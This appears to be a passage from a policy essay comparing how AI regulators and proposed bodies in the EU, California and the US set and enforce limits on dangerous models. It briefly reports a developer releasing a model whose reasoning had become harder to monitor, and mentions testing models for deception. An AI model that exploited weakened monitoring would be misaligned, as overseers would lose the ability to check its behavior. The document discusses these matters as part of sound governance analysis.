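The best public models had reached a task length of about 27 hours. If the trend continued, the figure would be about 270 hours a year later, or nearly seven working weeks. After five years it would be more than a thousand working years, which is mainly a reason not to rely on the trend for that long. Task length also doesn't measure danger, since a model could become much better at software without becoming more useful to someone making a biological weapon.

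Even so, a five-year term is far too long to go without checking capability lines. The EU's objection period alone could take six months, during which task length would roughly triple. The earlier sample statement of reasons allows the authority up to a year before it reconsiders its line, which also looks too long at this pace.

Different decisions need to be reviewed at different intervals. The authority could review its capability lines every three months, since they depend on what models can do. The legislature could vote on the risk limit every year or two, because people's willingness to accept a risk probably changes more slowly than AI does. A full review of whether the authority should exist could wait five years, so that reviewers would have a record to examine.

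Legislators could also tie reviews to progress instead of fixed dates. A law might require a review whenever task length has quadrupled, which would happen about every seven months now and less often if progress slowed. Someone other than the authority would have to measure task length, because the authority could otherwise postpone its own review.

### Whether lines should be easier to tighten than to loosen

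An authority that holds back a safe model can release it later, but it may be unable to recall a dangerous model once it has been released. A developer can switch off a model that it runs on its own servers, but if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can copy them and no order will get all the copies back.

Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 2 in its first six months and 10 after that. It has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and six months of testing would show whether it is. A dangerous model would do harm worth 100 if its weights were published, but 5 if it ran on the developer's servers until the developer withdrew it.

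| | Release now | Wait six months |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 12 − 0.1 × 100 = 2 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Developer's servers | 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (2 − 5) = 10.5 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

The authority should delay the release if the developer plans to publish the weights, but allow it if the model stays on the developer's servers. This is a reason to make lines easier to tighten than to loosen, at least for published models. For example, three of five members could tighten a line immediately, while loosening it would take four votes and 60 days' notice.

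There are good arguments against this. Delay can also do permanent harm, since patients may die waiting for a new drug. If false alarms are hard to correct, they accumulate, and the rules may end up stricter than anyone intended. Members might hesitate to tighten a line on early evidence if they knew they could not easily loosen it again. A four-vote rule also lets two members keep a line that most of the authority, the legislature and the public think is wrong.

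A legislature could limit these problems by making each emergency tightening expire after six months unless the authority confirms it and gives full reasons. It could also apply the stricter voting rule only to published weights. Models on servers call for somewhat more caution than the example suggests, because someone might steal their weights.

The same difference matters for overrides. Britain's three-month limit on overrides works for interest rates because the central bank can reverse most of the government's changes afterwards. If a government overrules an AI authority to let a developer publish a model's weights, the override is in effect permanent once the weights are out, even if it formally expires after three months. Legislators should therefore have to approve such an override before it takes effect. They could approve it afterwards if the model stays on servers, or if the government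 is blocking a model that the authority allowed.

### Emergencies and who may extend them

A technical body may find in an emergency that it lacks the power to act. For example, an AI authority whose mandate covers only new releases might discover that a model already in use is helping someone spread a disease. Tucker proposes that elected politicians formally extend the body's powers for a limited time. Salib and Skinner note that after the 2008 financial crisis, Congress similarly gave the US Treasury a veto over the Fed's emergency loans to companies other than banks.

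The official who uses an emergency power should not also decide how long it lasts. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement. After *Chadha*, Congress changed the law so that it needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to end one. Presidents can renew emergencies every year alone, and one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 has lasted more than four decades. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him.

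Requiring legislators to vote does not guarantee a careful review. In September 2020 British MPs spent 90 minutes debating whether to renew emergency coronavirus powers, then voted 330 to 24 to renew them. They could only keep or reject the temporary powers as a whole.

South Africa's constitution makes it harder to extend a state of emergency more than once. An emergency lasts up to 21 days. The National Assembly can then extend it for up to three months by a majority of its members, but every later extension needs 60%. A government with a narrow majority therefore needs support from other parties to extend the emergency again.

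An AI law could adapt this by letting the authority order companies to stop running a dangerous model for seven days, and letting the government extend the order to 28 days. After that, the legislature would have to approve each three-month extension, with a 60% majority required from the second one on. A divided legislature might let the power expire while the danger continued. The law could therefore keep an existing order against a particular model in force until the authority finished an ordinary decision about it, but bar new emergency orders in the meantime.

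## Testing current and proposed AI bodies against the conditions

No country has an AI authority like the one in the earlier examples. As of December 2026, the closest equivalents were the European Commission's AI Office, a California law on AI companies' safety plans, and a voluntary US federal review. Companies, academics and senators have proposed several others. They differ most in who decides how dangerous a model may be, under what mandate, and who can later change that decision.

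### The European Commission and its AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has stronger legal powers over AI models than California or the US federal government. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce this through its AI Office. According to Martino Lena, the Office can demand documents, test a model itself and request corrective measures. Those measures can include withdrawing the model from the EU market. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger.

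The EU's legislators defined systemic risk broadly, to cover harm to public health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole that can spread widely, but they set no maximum probability. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which asks them to state how much risk they will accept and to justify it. In practice the company sets the limit, and the AI Office can object if it finds the justification inadequate.

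A company can revise its criteria. The Commission can change the training compute threshold under Article 97, and EU legislators can amend the Act.

The Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, whom the Commission selects. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert. The Commission then decides whether to investigate.

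This arrangement has several advantages. Elected legislators helped write the Act, courts can review the Commission's decisions, and the EU treaties forbid Commissioners from taking instructions from any government. Companies can also update their criteria much faster than a legislature could.

The main objection is that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces. Martino Lena points out that developers still largely decide for themselves what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. For example, OpenAI reported that monitoring the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder and less reliable. It released Astra anyway, relying mainly on the model's good behavior, and said it would not accept any further loss in its ability to monitor that reasoning. The AI Office can ask OpenAI to explain this decision, but no EU rule specifies how much loss is too much.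 Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, which would help the Office see what developers are doing but would not give it a limit to enforce.

Martino Lena thinks it is overly optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards, because the technology moves so fast. This is a good argument against fixing the tests, which go out of date, but a weaker one against fixing how much risk people will tolerate.

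The AI Office is also part of the Commission, which negotiates trade deals and promotes European industry. During a trade dispute, Commissioners might be tempted to be lenient with an American AI model, and the Office's staff could not overrule them.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Gadinis notes that it requires large developers to publish their safety plans, which the law calls frameworks, and to report serious incidents within 15 days.

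A framework becomes partly binding once a company publishes it, because the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow the framework. The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. For these developers, the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The law defines a catastrophe but lets each company decide how much risk of one to accept, and Californians have no vote on that decision. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model with more than a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a competitor sets its limit at 1%. Both can comply if they publish their frameworks and follow them, even though the second framework allows a hundred times as much risk.

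SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law therefore helps enforce a company's current promises but does little to stop the company from weakening them when they become expensive to keep. The legislature can amend the law, and a state department must recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. Congress could also override the law.

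The best defense of SB 53 is that nobody yet knows enough to write stricter rules well. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, says governments may lock in bad policies if they act too early but leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* presents the law as a first step and says California still needs to strengthen verification.

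That part is difficult because inspectors need a standard to check against. Gadinis notes that California registered inspectors in September 2026 but asks what standard they would apply. Inspectors can usefully establish whether a developer kept its promises, but without a standard they can't establish whether those promises were adequate.

### Federal review in Washington

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then choose to give the government early access. The order says that nothing in the section on these reviews authorizes a mandatory license or permit.

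The threshold covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would fall outside it unless the model was also very good at hacking. The president can change the order, and the next president can revoke it, without asking Congress.

The order's defenders can point to its speed. Officials had about two months to design the review, while Congress has spent years arguing about AI. The NSA also knows a great deal about hacking and can use secret intelligence that a public body could not. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in form but says it builds significant institutions, and describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

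The main objection, which the Federation of American Scientists raises, is that one official both sets the secret standard and applies it.

It is also unclear how voluntary the review is. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that in June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's actions excessive. A developer that declines a voluntary review cannot be confident that the government will not intervene, and it doesn't know which capabilities would provoke a response. A published capability threshold would at least tell it what to prepare for.

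The government's civilian testers work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until this year. It tests AI models but has no power to block them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

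CAISSI is also moving closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in October the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) says that CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This may help agencies coordinate, but a tester who reports to the White House will find it harder to contradict a president who wants a model released.

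In June a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the center into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. A statute would make the center harder to abolish, but it would not by itself protect the staff or require them to publish.

### Three plans modeled on a brokers' regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organization that regulates American brokerage firms. The firms pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Since July 2026 three plans for AI have borrowed this design, each with less certain government involvement than the one before.

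Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published the first plan on July 14. Developers would submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and a standards body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. A board of independent technical experts would run the reviews under federal oversight. Participation would start as voluntary and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

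Hassabis's plan offers a way to pay for staff and computing power that governments struggle to afford. It also has unusually broad support within the industry. Claims Journal reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised it, as did Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who seldom agree.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, think the design could work but worry about who pays. They want money from outside the industry to fund the work of defining "safe", and would use companies' money only for shared testing equipment. To address this problem, FINRA gives public representatives more seats than industry, but concerns remain that those representatives drift from public priorities over time. The AI body would also have early access to every leading model, making it an obvious target for spies.

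A harder problem is that the technical experts would apparently choose the acceptable level of danger as well as measure it.

The second plan came from inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for a similar regulator that would report to the SEC. Its supporters hoped to replace the improvised interventions of June with something companies could predict. But Claims Journal found it unclear what tests the regulator would run, who would pay, or what the SEC would do. (The SEC mainly protects investors, and it is not obvious why it would be good at judging biological risks.)

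Officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organization, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that it went no further. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, had complained that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models, while a Chinese company caught up. An executive order would also have given the organization a weak legal basis, because compulsory participation would probably require a law.

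Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since decided to create a standards body on their own. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that they hope to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan says it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, but nobody has explained what it could do to a company that broke the rules.

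In the companies' defense, they can start without waiting for Congress, and the president cannot fire the people they appoint. A shared rule would also reduce their worry that competitors will be less careful, at least among the three of them.

The comparison with FINRA is weakest on enforcement. US law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels generally has to close. An AI company could leave the Standards Authority, and it would have a strong reason to leave if a competitor outside the group skipped a 30-day test and took its customers. Even FINRA's power to expel firms has limits. In 2024 an appeals court temporarily stopped it from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

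In *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, Cofone (2026) criticizes the fact that companies increasingly set the standards for their own AI systems. The Standards Authority would formalize this practice. Legislators could later adopt its standards, but until they do, no elected politician will have chosen them, and voters will have nobody to hold responsible for them.

### A standards board like the one for accounting

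Gadinis, a law professor, argues that any federal AI regulator would be flawed because the president could fire whoever ran it. He prefers the model used to set international accounting standards. In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up an international committee that worked as a club for about 25 years. Under pressure from the SEC, it cut its ties to industry in 2001. Board members became full-time, left their firms and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto, but only over board appointments. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

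In an AI version, an independent board would write the requirements, and auditors would check that each developer met them. The board could change the requirements, and governments could decide whether to adopt them.

Gadinis thinks companies have already built most of what such a board would need. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and it once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. This spring METR spent a month with unreleased models at four companies. Outsiders lack proof that companies follow their own procedures. Gadinis cites OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to check the chief executive but failed as soon as it tried.

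The accounting committee took 28 years to become independent, and METR's measurements suggest that AI models are improving too quickly for AI bodies to take that long. Private boards are also open to political pressure. In March 2009, members of Congress demanded that the American accounting board relax its rules on valuing banks' assets and threatened to act themselves if it refused. The board changed the rules three weeks later.

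Accounting standards also differ from AI rules because an investor who distrusts a company's accounts can sell the shares, while nobody can opt out of an engineered epidemic. Gadinis's board would be well suited to checking whether developers followed a rule, but poorly suited to deciding how many deaths to risk when setting it.

### Plans for a federal regulator

Sunstein, by contrast, wants an AI Regulatory Commission on the familiar American model. It would have five members and the power to investigate, make rules, demand reports, fine companies and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He leaves open whether it should license models. It might have to issue a first report on the dangers within 90 days, perhaps with a classified version.

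A commission like this would follow the usual rulemaking procedures and answer to the courts, so there would be decades of experience to draw on in making its officials explain themselves. Sunstein himself raises the objection that, after *Slaughter*, Congress probably can't protect the commission's members from dismissal.

The mandate also lacks detail. Sunstein suggests that the commission generally consider costs and benefits, "specified and spelled out in a sentence or two". In the earlier example, counting deaths worldwide instead of economic damage alone moved the line by a factor of 100. Congress could settle which harms to count in one sentence, but it would have to be much more specific than the sentences legislators usually write.

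*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes talks on a narrower proposal between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The proposal would give developers a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

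Under a duty of care, the developer first decides what is reasonable, but the government may disagree, and a judge may disagree with both. This flexibility works well for dangers that nobody foresaw, but a developer might not learn what the duty required until after it had spent heavily on training.

The senators had not agreed who would run the tests and had published no bill text by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, wants scientists at the national laboratories to run them.

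Thune's plan has the support of people who could pass a law. Asked about frontier models in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026), Thune said, "Guardrails there make sense to me." But Gadinis calls the proposed office "an implementer wearing an oversight badge", because its head would work for the president. If that president opposed AI rules, the office might never block anything. The proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, so a passive federal office could leave the public with less protection than it has now.

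Trump's opposition is a serious obstacle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus in Congress, and bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by the end of September. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January.

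The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would have Congress itself set the most important limit on AI. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).

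This is the only plan of these in which elected politicians clearly make the main value choice. If they think no benefit justifies the risk of superintelligence, they can vote for a ban and defend it to voters. Reason's objection is that the listed traits could cover AI systems people already use. Public support is also doubtful, since voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll clearly preferred safety standards to a ban. A cabinet department would also be less insulated from politics than almost any other kind of agency, so a later president could choose a secretary who read the list of traits very narrowly.

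### The bodies compared

The table marks each arrangement as it stands, or as its supporters have described it. It marks a condition "unmet" if the plan leaves something important about it undecided, because nobody could rely on that part of the plan yet. The marks are judgments, and supporters would dispute some of them. Hassabis's plan and the draft order share a row because their designs are so similar.

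| Body | Reason to insulate | Settled goal | Value choices | Checkable objective | Protected members | Reasons | Accountability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission and AI Office | Met: governments may want to spare a valuable model | Partly: legislators agreed on the aim, not its price | Partly: the law names harms; companies choose the risk | Partly: compute is countable; "systemic risk" is vague | Partly: Commissioners are protected; the Office answers to them | Met: treaty duty and court review | Partly: answers to Parliament; no count of both errors | Met: legislators can revoke delegated powers |
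| California's SB 53 | Partly: companies face the temptation and keep the decision | Partly: the harm is agreed, the price is not | Partly: the law defines the harm; companies choose the risk | Partly: outsiders can compare conduct with promises | Unmet: no expert body; an elected official enforces | Partly: companies must justify changes | Partly: incident reports, but no count of false alarms | Met: ordinary state law with yearly advice on updates |
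| Order 14409 and CAISSI | Partly: presidents face pressure, but the review is voluntary | Partly: voters want testing; the president opposes binding rules | Unmet: the NSA director chooses the threshold | Unmet: the threshold is secret | Unmet: the president can dismiss the director | Unmet: the framework is unpublished | Unmet: CAISSI has stopped publishing | Partly: a president can revoke it alone |
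| Hassabis's body and the draft order | Partly: compulsory only at a later stage, if at all | Partly: voters want testing; the administration is split | Unmet: no elected politician sets the risk | Unmet: tests undecided | Partly: outside experts, but industry money | Unmet: no duty described | Partly: a federal supervisor with an unclear role | Partly: depends on an order or law nobody has passed |
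| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Partly: helps rivals trust each other, but they can leave | Partly: voters want testing, but had no say in this plan | Unmet: companies choose | Unmet: standards unwritten | Partly: safe from the president, not from the companies | Unmet: no duty described | Unmet: no public supervisor | Unmet: legislators granted no power they could withdraw |
| Gadinis's standards board | Partly: keeps standards from the president, but auditing mostly needs expertise | Partly: voters want testing, not necessarily by a private board | Unmet: the board chooses | Partly: auditors could check a standard, once written | Met: full-time, separately paid, no company ties | Partly: the standard is public | Partly: regulators check appointments only | Partly: governments can stop recognizing the standard |
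| Sunstein's commission | Met: its orders would attract pressure | Partly: voters want rules; leaders disagree | Partly: Congress requires cost-benefit analysis but not the values in it | Unmet: no stated limit | Partly: five members and an unenforceable pledge | Met: usual rulemaking duties and court review | Partly: an early report, but no measure of errors | Partly: Congress can amend the law, subject to veto |
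| Thune's office | Met: it could block valuable models | Partly: both parties are negotiating; the president objects | Partly: Congress names the risks but no limit | Unmet: no published text | Unmet: its head would work for the president | Partly: companies could challenge a block in court | Partly: Senate oversight, details unsettled | Partly: no review date reported |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Unmet: Congress makes the main decision itself | Unmet: most voters prefer standards to a ban | Met: elected politicians choose the ban | Partly: listed traits, but hard to measure | Unmet: a secretary serves at the president's pleasure | Partly: usual duties of a department would apply | Partly: ordinary congressional oversight | Partly: lifting the ban needs a new law |

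The European arrangement meets the conditions best, largely because the EU already had courts, treaties and legislative controls before AI became a concern. No arrangement fully meets the condition that its objective be checkable. The Commission can measure the computing power used to train a model, and Californians can compare a company's conduct with its promises, but neither check shows whether the public is safe enough.

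American plans involve a trade-off between protecting members and leaving value choices to elected politicians. Gadinis's board would be well protected from the president, but it would decide for itself how much risk is acceptable. Sanders and Casar would have Congress decide that and a secretary enforce the decision, but the president could replace the secretary at any time.

Adding up the marks would be a mistake, because a clear duty to give reasons does not make up for a secret threshold, and a sunset clause does little good if a developer has already published a dangerous model's weights. The conditions also matter less for some jobs than for others. CAISSI, for example, cannot forbid anything, so holding it to every rule that applies to a central bank would be too strict.

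### Advising instead of deciding

An advisory body tests a model and recommends what to do, and a minister or legislature decides. CAISI and the EU's scientific panel both work roughly like this. An advisory body needs less justification than one that makes the decisions itself, because it has less power.

A body that only advises a minister needs no reason to be independent of elections beyond the ordinary value of honest advice. The public need not have agreed on the goal, because voters can punish the minister for a bad decision. The minister can choose how much risk to accept in each case and can ignore the advice if it is wrong, so an override or a sunset clause matters much less.

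Other conditions remain almost as strict for advisers. Members still need protection from dismissal, because an adviser who fears it may call a dangerous model safe. In US law, *Slaughter* leaves room for Congress to protect people who only investigate and inform. The adviser must also publish its evidence and reasons so that voters can tell when a minister has ignored a warning. Somebody must check its forecasts too, because a minister with bad information will make bad decisions without realizing it.

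An adviser can also make value choices by accident if it calls the help a model gives attackers "unacceptable" in its report instead of estimating the probability of harm.

The price of this weaker role is credibility. Suppose safeguards cost a developer $50 million, and a blocked release would cost it $400 million. If safeguards would be sure to prevent a block, the developer should pay for them whenever

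*chance of a block × $400 million > $50 million*

which means a chance above 12.5%. A binding authority that blocks 90% of unsafe models easily passes that level. Now suppose an adviser spots the same 90%, but the minister follows its advice only one time in ten. The chance of a block falls to 9%, and the developer saves its money. If publishing the advice shames the minister into following it three times in ten, the chance rises to 27% and the safeguards are worth buying again. So an adviser that publishes can affect developers' behavior, while one that reports privately, as CAISSI now seems to, may have little effect.

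The US National Transportation Safety Board shows that advice can work well but slowly. The board investigates crashes and recommends changes but cannot order them. The transportation secretary must respond in writing within 90 days to each recommendation addressed to the department, and recipients adopt most of the board's recommendations. But the board began calling for systems that stop trains automatically after a 1969 collision in Connecticut, and Congress did not require them until 2008, after a crash near Los Angeles killed 25 people. Railroads could learn from earlier crashes, but a body advising on AI might not get a chance to repeat a warning that was ignored for that long.

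Advice can also become binding without anyone saying so. If the government responds to a bad test result with export controls, as it might after the events of June, the testers have a large share of the power to block. The same is true if a minister always follows their recommendations. Legislators should then apply the stricter conditions, whatever the law calls the body.

Britain uses a compromise in financial regulation. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can recommend that other regulators act, and they must either comply or explain publicly why they won't. An AI law could similarly block a model's release for 30 days after an adverse recommendation, then let a minister allow it by signing a public statement of reasons. The minister would still make the value judgment, but would have to take public responsibility for it. A developer could still hope for a sympathetic minister,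 but would have to ask that minister to overrule a published warning.
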